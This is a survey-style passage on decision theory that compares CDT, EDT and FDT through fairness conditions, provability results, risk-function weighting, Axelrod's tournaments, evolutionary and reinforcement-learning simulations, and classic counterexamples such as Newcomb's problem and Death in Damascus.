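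Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed a similar condition, calling a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. "Behaviour" has to include what she would do in situations that never arise. For example, the driver leaves the hitchhiker to die in the desert because of what she would have done at the cash machine, which she never reaches. The draft that Schwarz refereed explicitly mentioned "counterfactual" behaviour.

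This condition excludes problems that penalize an agent for using a particular procedure or for what she would do in another problem. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. CDT agents would collect the money and FDT agents would not, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this shows which theory is better for making decisions.

Greene requires problems to meet a condition called *theory-extensionality*, which means that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, that is no mark against CDT. Greene compares it to a trial in which someone poisons all and only the patients who receive a flu treatment. Patients on the placebo would do better, but we would learn nothing about the treatment. He also requires agents to have accurate beliefs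 for a similar reason, since nobody expects a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have the flu.

The mind reader rewards a disposition to take both boxes. People who follow many different theories could have that disposition, so her offer appears to be theory-extensional even though it isn't fair.

| Problem | Action-determined | Fair (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Theory-extensional (Greene) |
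|---|---|---|---|
| A choice that nobody predicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mind reader pays people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem | No | No | Yes |
| A demon kills everyone who uses CDT | No | No | No |

### Whether the conditions are neutral

In his referee report, Schwarz objects that the fairness condition can't settle anything until we know what "depends on" means, and that the meaning we choose will favour one theory or another.

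Suppose dependence is evidential, so that an outcome depends on the agent's behaviour if her behaviour is good evidence about it. EDT will then often outperform FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the 2026 post that renewed the argument over MacAskill's essay, gives an example. A predictor in Newcomb's problem looks up whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, and doesn't model the agent herself. Under FDT she should take both boxes, because a different output of her decision function would not have given her a different professor. If this method is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the one-boxers still end up far richer on average. A defender of EDT can call this a fair problem on which FDT does worse, but a defender of FDT will say that it is another version of the smoking lesion problem.

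Causal theorists agree with FDT's defenders that we should ask what *would* happen if the agent behaved differently. But they will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can no longer control when she chooses. Schwarz thinks they can say the same about every other case in which FDT supposedly does better.

On a third reading, the outcome depends on what the agent's decision function returns. Schwarz can vaguely see a sense in which FDT agents would do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all. But he considers that sense peculiar and tailored to FDT, and he knows of no independent test by which FDT always wins.

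It may also be unclear whether a predictor computes the agent's decision function at all. In a passage that the 2026 post quotes, MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours wouldn't. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the calculators themselves determines which description is correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a given predictor makes a problem fair. One commenter on LessWrong answered that two processes count as running the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps us work out the output of the other. This criterion deals with the calculators, but it needs further restriction, because knowing what an agent chooses also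 helps us work out what kind of professor she had.

The outcome in the smoking lesion problem depends on whether the agent has the lesion as well as on whether she smokes, so a literal reading of the fairness condition would exclude the problem. FDT's defenders would then lose their standard example of a problem in which FDT does better than EDT. The condition is presumably meant to allow outside facts that don't depend on how the agent decides, but the three sides disagree about which facts those are.

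The 2026 post gives a version of the mind reader's offer in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and leaves it empty for everyone else, so two-boxers get rich. The post concedes that this may seem unfair, but notes that Newcomb's problem also ties people's money to their views about a decision problem. FDT's defenders could claim only that their theory gets the most of whatever utility depends on the agent's algorithm. But then CDT's defenders could claim that theirs gets the most utility in the causal sense, and EDT's defenders could claim the same in the evidential sense.

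A commenter replied that for any theory, one can invent a being who rewards people for not following it. People call such problems unfair for this reason, and the claim about FDT was only about fair ones. This is a good answer to another example in the post, a law under which the government tortures everyone who believes FDT. It is a weaker answer to the mirror image of Newcomb's problem, where the reward is for a choice. An agent in Newcomb's problem has the rewarded choice in front of her, while an agent in the mirror image can do nothing with the box that would count as two-boxing. But a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is no better in this respect, because neither option can put a million dollars in an empty box. So the words "at hand" distinguish the two problems only for someone who already thinks that a present choice can matter to a past prediction.

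Greene's condition is more neutral, since a causal theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional and still take both boxes. But it settles less, because it does not exclude the mirror image and we still have to decide whether to vary acts or theories before we can say who wins Newcomb's problem.

### Whether one procedure could win every fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every setting. They hope for a general-purpose theory that at least matches its rivals in every fair problem, if someone can define fairness satisfactorily. They have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

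Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate experiment, but this doesn't worry him, because no act is best in every situation either. His view only requires a theory to do best in the problem being tested, and a different theory may do best in the next. One drawback is that a list of winning choices, one for each problem, would do as well as any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a person could outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them at the right times. They think FDT is an improvement because it is a single rule that needs no adjustment between problems.

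Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a game that threatens their hope. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yet the rules are the same for everyone, since a CDT agent who made the copy's choice would lose too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of herself. But they don't know how to find the matching game for every problem, or whether one always exists.

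Schwarz's Procreation case, in which the agent's father followed FDT, has much the same structure. The agent wants to exist but would rather not have children. The best result for her is that FDT recommends having children, so that her father has her, and that she has none herself. A CDT agent with an FDT father can get this result, but an FDT agent can't, because she follows the same recommendation as her father. If the father had followed CDT, he would probably have had no children, and then neither kind of agent would exist.

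Benja Fallenstein proved that every theory in a certain class faces a game of this kind, building on an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. In Fallenstein's setting, a decision problem is a program that can run the agent to determine what it does. The agent is a program that can prove theorems about the problem but cannot run it. If it could, each program could end up waiting for the other. A problem counts as fair if any two agents that act alike get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation is fair by this definition.

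Take any theory T and a problem with two buttons, A and B. The "evil" problem for T works like this:

1. The program determines which button T would press in this very problem. This sounds circular, but a theorem of provability logic, which studies what a mathematical system can prove about its own proofs, guarantees a definite answer.
2. Any agent who presses the same button as T gets $100.
3. Any agent who presses the other button gets $200.

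If T presses A, then A pays $100 and B pays $200. An agent that always presses B gets $200. T can't do better by reasoning more carefully, because if it pressed B instead, B would pay $100. The argument works for any T, so no theory in the class does best on every fair problem.

Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result about a version of updateless decision theory. An agent using this version searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that one leads to the second-best outcome, and so on, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof. For every provably fair problem, there are true axioms that would let such an agent do as well as any agent can. In the button problem, adding the axioms that A pays $100 and B pays $200 would be enough. This doesn't contradict the first result, because an agent with extra axioms is a different agent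 and has its own evil problem.

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein shows that the updateless agent does at least as well as any given rival if it can prove what that rival would choose and get. So an evil problem may show only that the winner has information the loser lacks. That is a weaker objection to a theory than a case in which an agent following it fails to use information it has.

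But these guarantees apply only when the problem runs the agent, and some predictors instead try to prove what the agent will do. Suppose one predictor pays if it can prove that the agent will press A, and another pays if it can prove that she will press B. An agent can easily win either game by always pressing the button that game rewards, but no agent in Fallenstein's class can win both. If the proof system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and an agent of this kind would then press the same button in both games. So if the predictors could prove that she presses different buttons, they could also prove that their system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

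The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, are about methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. Every such method does equally well on average if all possible functions get equal weight. For example, suppose two closed boxes each contain either $1 or nothing, and a player may open only one. If the four possible arrangements are equally likely, always opening the left box wins 50 cents on average, and so does every other rule.

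This does not show that all decision procedures are equally good. The player knows nothing about the boxes, but an agent facing a decision problem has a description of the payoffs, and a procedure that uses it will usually do better than one that ignores it. A similar argument applies to the demons and mind readers, though. For every world where FDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get nothing, there is another where the payoffs are reversed. If we count all such worlds equally, the two theories tie. We can break the tie by excluding some problems, as the fairness conditions do, or by giving some more weight than others.

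### Weighting the problems

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general way to compare procedures whose results vary from case to case. He was thinking of statistical procedures, such as rules for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting a few of them. His *risk function*, R(θ, d), is the expected loss from using procedure d when the true state of the world is θ. We can apply it here by letting θ be the problem that the agent faces. It gives three ways of judging a procedure:

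- A procedure is *admissible* if no other procedure has at least as low a risk in every problem and a lower risk in at least one.
- A procedure is *minimax* if its highest risk is as low as possible.
- A procedure is *Bayes* if it has the lowest average risk, given a weight for each problem: w₁ × R(θ₁, d) + … + wₙ × R(θₙ, d).

A procedure's loss is the amount by which it falls short of the best result in the table. Economists call the second rule "minimax regret" when losses are defined this way. In Newcomb's problem with 99% accuracy, CDT's risk is $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent who abstains gives up $1,000 for nothing.

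| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 979,000 | 0 |
| EDT | 0 | 1,000 |

Both theories are admissible in this comparison, since each does better than the other in one problem. EDT is minimax, because it never loses more than $1,000. To find out which is Bayes, let w be the share of problems that are Newcomb problems, with smoking lesions making up the rest. CDT has the lower average risk if

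w × 979,000 < (1 − w) × 1,000, or w < 1/980.

So CDT comes out ahead only if smoking lesions outnumber Newcomb problems by more than 979 to 1.

This ratio depends heavily on the details of the stories. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, one-boxing is better by $199,000 on average, and the ratio falls to 199 to 1. Yudkowsky replaces the smoking story with one about chewing gum, which protects against throat abscesses but is popular with people whose genes make abscesses likely. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% for people with the gene and from 11% to 8% for people without it. Suppose half the population has the gene and a life is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent who refuses gum because chewing it would be bad news then loses $65,000 on average, and the ratio CDT requires is only about 15 to 1.

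Adding another problem changes the ratio too. In the version of the Death story that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death will be wherever the agent goes, and fleeing costs her $1,000. An EDT agent stays at home. They calculate that an agent following Joyce's version of CDT flees 49.95% of the time, which costs her about $500 on average. If this problem is as common as the smoking lesion, the original ratio of 979 to 1 rises to about 1,956 to 1.

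The weights are hard to determine. Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. He also thinks Ahmed and Price have argued convincingly that EDT gives the wrong advice in a case like the smoking lesion only if the case is highly unusual. So both numbers in the ratio may be close to zero, and we have little evidence about which is larger.

A third procedure that one-boxes and smokes has a risk of 0 in both problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT is such a procedure. CDT and EDT are then both inadmissible, and the third procedure is minimax. It is also Bayes for any weights on the two problems, so we can choose it without knowing how common each problem is.

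The weights matter again if we add a problem that the third procedure loses. Suppose we include the mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and she is never wrong. The third procedure loses $1,000,000 each time someone meets her, and CDT loses $979,000 each time someone meets Newcomb's predictor. CDT has the lower average risk if the mind reader is at least 98% as common as the predictor. If we exclude her as unfair, the third procedure wins whatever the weights are.

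A causal theorist can reject the table itself, because its figures let the contents of the opaque box vary with the agent's procedure. If we instead compare agents who find the same contents, CDT's risk is 0 in both original problems, while the third procedure's risk is 1,000 in Newcomb's problem, so CDT wins or ties whatever weights we give the problems.

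## Procedures compared in evolution, learning and computation

Deciding how much weight to give each problem is hard largely because we don't know which problems an agent will meet. A computer model removes that uncertainty, because its programmer decides which agents meet, the payoff for each choice and how to keep score. The best-known examples are two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

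### Two prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to find out how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. On each move, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These were his payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
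| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores higher on any single move, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect get 1 each per move when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

Fourteen experts submitted programs to Axelrod's first tournament. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The highest total score won. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won with an average of 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each that two players get if they always cooperate. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, although the entrants had seen an analysis of the first. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving quickly and being easy to understand.

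*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from the first tournament, which show how narrowly Tit for Tat won. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with an average of 500. Against a program by Graaskamp that finished ninth, Tit for Tat got 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 310. If Graaskamp's entry is removed and all other scores stay the same, Tit for Tat's average falls to 498 and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins with 514.

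Rapoport and colleagues changed the tournament format by splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and having the group winners meet in a final. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. When they ranked the programs by the number of opponents each one beat, Tit for Tat came last. It can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only in reply to a defection.

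The result of the second tournament is more robust. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so chance could have produced a different winner in 1980. Knight and colleagues also added newer strategies and found that Tit for Tat was hard to beat as long as the original entries made up most of the field, and that the original field had suited it especially well. Tit for Tat never came first in a tournament of 176 strategies that *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) repeated 50,000 times.

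### Decision theories in an evolving population

Tit for Tat is a fixed rule for a single game, so we can learn little about methods of reasoning from its record. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had agents that follow different decision theories compete for places in a population.

His first game was a prisoner's dilemma that each pair of agents played only once. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 7 points and mutual defection gave each 4. If only one defected, she got 10 and her partner got 1. A third of the 10,000 agents followed FDT, another third always defected, as CDT recommends in a one-off game, and the rest always cooperated. Before choosing, each agent received a signal about her partner's type that was right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and gave 0.1% a new type at random.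 High scorers were more likely to be copied, and low scorers were more likely to be removed.

An FDT agent who thinks that her partner also follows FDT expects the partner to reason as she does, so she cooperates. With anyone else she defects. In the first generation, this gave the following averages:

- FDT agents: 6.8
- CDT agents: 6.1
- Cooperators: 3.1

FDT agents took over the population, but they needed a signal that was about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. When CDT agents started with a large majority, FDT agents still took over, but only because of random changes of type. Without those changes, CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

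The result depends on a signal that nobody can fake. Suppose one mutant sends the same signals as an FDT agent but always defects. In the first generation, she would average 4 against defectors, 10 against cooperators and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against FDT agents, or 7.8 overall. She would do better than anyone in Topper's population, at least until FDT agents learned to distrust the signal.

Topper also left out EDT, citing its problems and its unpopularity. But an EDT agent would treat her cooperation as evidence that a partner of the same type will cooperate, so she could presumably have matched an FDT agent in this game. The simulation shows CDT agents losing to agents who cooperate with their own kind, and such cooperation isn't specific to FDT.

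The second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, where EDT and FDT do give different advice. The large prize was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and CDT agents average 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT therefore took over quickly, even in a population that began with only CDT agents. If p is the predictor's accuracy, H the large prize and L the small one, FDT agents do better than CDT agents when (2p − 1) × H > p × L. Otherwise FDT agents also take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents. Topper tried six runs with random prizes and accuracies, and FDT quickly took over in three.

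Topper hoped to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument. But causal theorists already agree that agents who leave the small prize end up richer on average. They deny only that this average is the right measure. Topper's agents reproduce according to their winnings over all rounds, including those in which the predictor left the large box empty because of what they would have done, so he assumes the answer to the question in dispute.

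In the third game, agents guessed a number between 0 and 100, and the best guess was the one closest to two-thirds of the average. FDT agents competed with CDT agents and random guessers. Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when they estimated the average, because he saw no clear way for them to predict each other. When each type made up a third of the population, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

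Topper admits this is a rather shallow model of CDT. A CDT agent can't treat her guess as affecting other people's, but she can still predict what they will guess. If CDT agents predicted one another correctly, both types would guess 20. The average would be (50 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 30, and two-thirds of that is 20, so FDT would have no advantage.

### What a learning agent settles on

An agent can also acquire a way of choosing by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward each action brings and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. This usually works when rewards depend only on what the program does.

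*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as its actions. A policy here can assign a probability to each action. In the paper's example, drivers who know that self-driving cars are always careful may cut in front of them more often. A test in which a car drove carefully only on random days would miss this effect.

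In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. The contents are worth 10 and the other box is worth 5.

- Taking one box pays 10p on average.
- Taking both pays 10p + 5.
- The policy as a whole pays p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to take only the opaque box every time, which yields a reward of 10. But suppose a value-based learner starts out doing this 90% of the time. It finds that taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 14, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both averages fall, but taking both still yields 5 more, so the learner ends up always taking both boxes for a reward of 5.

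Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the actions it rates highest, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring too early may keep taking one box, because it never finds out what taking both would pay.

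Some learners never settle on a policy. In a two-city version of the Death story, the agent gets 10 if she avoids Death and nothing otherwise. Her best policy is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. A common kind of learner nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest, so it can't choose evenly and keeps switching which city it favors. Another kind varies its choices more smoothly and usually learns the right mixture in a similar game, but Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions where it can't settle either.

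These results depend on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each action with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't evade prediction by randomizing, the box is usually full when the learner takes only that box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners in a version of Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility.

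The results also depend on whether the learner evaluates single acts or whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies usually end up with the policy that earns the highest reward. The designer of a learner therefore faces the same choice between judging acts and judging procedures. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer assigns the rewards, the agent may act according to the decision theory the overseer uses to score actions, instead of the agent's own.

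Bell and colleagues left open how other kinds of learner would do. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested one that considers several models of its environment without assigning probabilities to them. It rates each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable model and picks the policy with the highest rating. If one option has an expected reward between 4 and 9, depending on the model, and another has an expected reward of 5 under every model, it picks the second. After an observation, it keeps track of the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices agree with its earlier evaluation. In this respect it resembles an agent who evaluates policies from the prior.

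Aryal and colleagues report that their agent picks the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than classical agents. This is a first demonstration on small problems, and the agent starts with a description of the type of environment it is in, so the result doesn't show that an agent could discover for itself that its rewards depend on its policy.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a broader test, which scores an agent by its average performance across many environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

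### The best program for a given machine

The decision theorists' agents pay nothing for thinking, but a real program has to run on a machine of limited speed. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a standard that takes this into account. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected value over a given class of environments:

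l\* = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l that can run on M

M is the machine, E is the class of environments and U is the utility function. Agent(l, M) is the agent produced by running program l on M, and V is the expected utility of placing that agent in the environments in E. "Argmax" returns the program with the highest V.

Suppose a machine can run a quick program that answers in one second and is right 80% of the time, or a thorough one that takes ten seconds and is always right. Some environments allow ten seconds to answer, and the others allow only one. The thorough program is better only if more than 80% of cases allow ten seconds. On a machine ten times as fast, the thorough program takes one second, so it is better in both kinds of environment. The best program therefore depends on both the machine and the environments.

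Bounded optimality gives a precise form to what Greene calls non-idealized decision theory. Russell and Subramanian argue that one can construct programs and prove them bounded optimal, and they do so for a restricted class of designs. The definition can also cover Newcomb's problem, where a program that takes one box scores higher only if the predictor reads it before filling the box. Timing also matters in Greene's experiments.

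### A good rule in an unusual case

The economist Robert Aumann used a similar idea to explain how people behave. An *act-rational* person chooses the best act in each situation, while a *rule-rational* person follows a rule that does best on average over many situations that seem alike to her, even though it sometimes leads to a bad act. He connected this distinction with evolution in *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995) and later discussed it in *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality*.

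Aumann's example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum such as $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. If the players are strangers who will never meet again, a responder who cares only about money should accept $10, but many people refuse such low offers, perhaps out of pride. In a lecture hosted by the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque, Aumann says that economists should explain where feelings like pride come from and not take them as given. His explanation is that refusing insulting offers is usually a good rule, because other people find out and make better offers later. People follow the rule even in the experiment, where nobody finds out.

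Suppose that refusing $10 brings a person $30 in better offers later if other people find out, which happens nine times out of ten, and nothing otherwise. If she always refuses, she gains an average of 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $10 = $17 per offer compared with always accepting. If she refuses only when other people would find out, she gains 0.9 × $20 = $18. Always refusing is therefore better only if telling the cases apart costs her more than $1 per offer.

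The responder's situation therefore differs from the hitchhiker's. The responder who refuses $10 in an anonymous experiment gets nothing in return and would do better with a more precise rule if she could apply it with little effort. The hitchhiker can't improve her policy by making an exception at the cash machine, because the driver would foresee it. The two situations become more alike if other people can see which rule someone follows. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) studies the strategic advantages of treating different games alike when an opponent may observe this.

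### Changing what agents care about

If agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins do better, we might expect evolution to have produced agents who don't follow CDT. Schwarz replies that evolution could have changed what agents want rather than how they decide. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for the details.

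In his example, the police arrest Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. If Twinky cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, however, she looks at the total. If the clone stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve 10 years either way. Twinky therefore has reason to stay silent, even using CDT. Similarly, a man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than give in to her will refuse to pay.

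In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, how well a CDT agent does depends on whom she cares about. If she cared equally about every partner, she would always cooperate. She would average 3.1 in the first generation, like Topper's cooperators, and her kind would die out. But if she cared only about partners who seemed to be of her own type, she would cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. Agents like her could replace the FDT agents without changing the result, since they would make the same choices and also average 6.8. Selection acts on what agents do, so a simulation like this can't show which decision theory they use.

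The two kinds of agent would behave differently in Newcomb's problem, where caring about others gives a CDT agent no reason to take only one box. Schwarz accepts this drawback because he thinks the problem practically never arises.

These results may be evidence about what is rational, or only about what spreads. Greene holds that a simulation can be direct evidence about rationality, provided that its payoffs measure what the agents want and its environment is a fair test. A causal theorist can accept every figure and draw no conclusion about any single choice. People can therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about the learner that ends up with 5 instead of 10 in Newcomb's problem. Someone who judges procedures will say that it learned badly, while a causal theorist can say that it correctly learned that the second box always adds 5.

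Evolution selects for the number of descendants, which may differ from what the agents want. In a population facing Schwarz's Procreation case, FDT would spread because its followers have children, even though they would be less happy than the CDT agents, who die out.

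## What a counterexample shows

Simulations compare procedures over thousands of rounds, but most arguments about decision theories rest on a single imagined case. A philosopher describes a situation, works out what a theory recommends in it, and claims the recommendation is wrong. People who argue this way don't always intend the counterexample to show the same thing.

### Three uses of a case

- As an *intuition to match*. It seems clear what the agent should do, and a theory that disagrees loses some credibility. A theory with enough other merits can survive a few odd answers.
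- As a *refutation*. CDT and EDT are claims about every decision, so a single decision where the claim is false refutes it, however rarely anyone faces that decision. But this only works on people who agree that the recommendation is wrong.
- As a *symptom*. The wrong answer comes from a fault in how the theory works, so the theory will go wrong wherever that fault matters. The critic then needs a diagnosis as well as a verdict.

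Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, looks for a theory that fits two of his intuitions. He finds it obvious that one should take both boxes and that CDT's answer to another puzzle is wrong. MacAskill uses Bomb as a refutation, because taking the bomb violates a principle that he thinks any decision theory should respect. Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe their cases as fatal to CDT and EDT, but also explain where they think each theory goes wrong. They think EDT gives weight to spurious correlations, while CDT ignores some correlations that matter because it leaves out logical dependence. Greene treats a case as an experiment and judges a theory by how well its users do in it, whether or not the result seems intuitive.

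Schwarz denies that philosophers commonly agree that CDT and EDT are both faulty. He knows of no case where a properly stated CDT gives a problematic answer, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same about EDT. If a theory's defenders accept its answers in the familiar cases, a critic can't refute it just by repeating those cases.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

CDT and EDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, so they can't both be right about every decision. The problem doesn't establish which is wrong, since each theory's defenders accept its answer.

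The hitchhiker's problem can't help us choose between CDT and EDT, because an agent who follows either one keeps her $1,000 at the cash machine. But it does test a common reason for preferring EDT, which is that CDT's followers foreseeably end up poor while one-boxers get rich. Anyone who rejects CDT for that reason should also reject EDT, because its followers foreseeably end up stranded in the desert. Greene makes this point with the transparent Newcomb problem and concludes that the success of EDT agents "does not generalize". One can still accept EDT for other reasons, and a causal theorist can still deny that the hitchhiker should pay.

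Greene also discusses Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's principle that if an agent can work out that she would consider one option best whatever she learned, she should choose that option now. EDT violates this principle, since its followers take one box when the opaque box is closed but would take both if they could see inside. The principle permits taking both boxes in both versions of the problem, as CDT recommends, or one box in both versions, as FDT recommends.

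Soares and Levinstein have a case, XOR Blackmail, in which EDT agents lose money and CDT agents do not. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

- she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter, or
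- she has termites and will not pay when she gets the letter.

When she gets the letter, she can infer that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. Suppose one house in ten has them, so a group of 1,000 homeowners has 100 infested houses whether its members would pay or refuse. If they would pay, the 900 without termites get letters and pay $900,000 in total. If they would refuse, the 100 with termites get letters and pay nothing.

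| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### Why an exception is not a repair

Suppose a causal theorist decides that one-boxing is rational and adds a clause to CDT: "In Newcomb's problem, take only the opaque box." The new theory gives the answer she wants in the original problem, but unless she extends the clause, it gives the old answer in Joyce's version with the bank account. It also still recommends that the hitchhiker keep her money.

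A theorist can respond to a counterexample by adding a clause to her theory to cover that case. If she only wanted to match an intuition, she has succeeded, but her theory is now more complicated. If the case refuted her original claim, that claim is still false, and the only support for the new clause is the case she wrote it for. Anyone could protect any theory this way. If the case was a symptom of a fault in the theory, the clause hides the symptom, and she still hasn't found the fault.

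A repair should apply to problems its inventor wasn't thinking of, so that other people can check it. *Egan and Agents* proposes a revision of EDT that is harder to classify. The agent first tests whether EDT would mislead her. If it would, she sets the relevant conditional probabilities equal, so that her choice no longer counts as evidence about the state of the world. This rule is general, but it is a real repair only if there is a reason for the test besides the fact that it picks out the cases where EDT gives bad answers.

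### Death in Damascus

Some of the best-known objections to CDT come from cases where an agent's opinion of an option changes as she leans towards choosing it. Gibbard and Harper introduced the oldest of these cases to decision theory, and Solomon retells a version of it in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. Death has an appointment book that is never wrong, and he makes his appointments weeks in advance. An agent meets him in the market at Damascus. Death is surprised to see her and says he has an appointment with her tomorrow. She has heard of a man who fled to Aleppo after a similar meeting, so she wonders whether to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus.

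Soares and Levinstein make the cities unequal. Staying in Damascus is free, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and the agent values her life at $1,000. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. She is then 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, and the causal formula gives these scores:

- Stay: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100
- Flee: 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899

Fleeing looks much better. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and then staying looks better.

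Joyce defends CDT by arguing that the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because its result is new evidence about what she will do and therefore about where Death is. She should keep revising her beliefs until they stop changing. That happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, because both options then score 499.5. Joyce holds that she may then choose either. Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks that at this point CDT determines only what she should believe, not how she should act.

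Soares and Levinstein find this unsatisfactory. An agent who follows Joyce's theory will nearly half the time pay $1 to die in Aleppo, although she knows that fleeing won't save her. A score of 499.5 also suggests that she has about an even chance of survival, when she is certain that she will die. A causal theorist can answer that the score measures what going to a city would bring about, given her uncertainty about where Death already is, and isn't a forecast.

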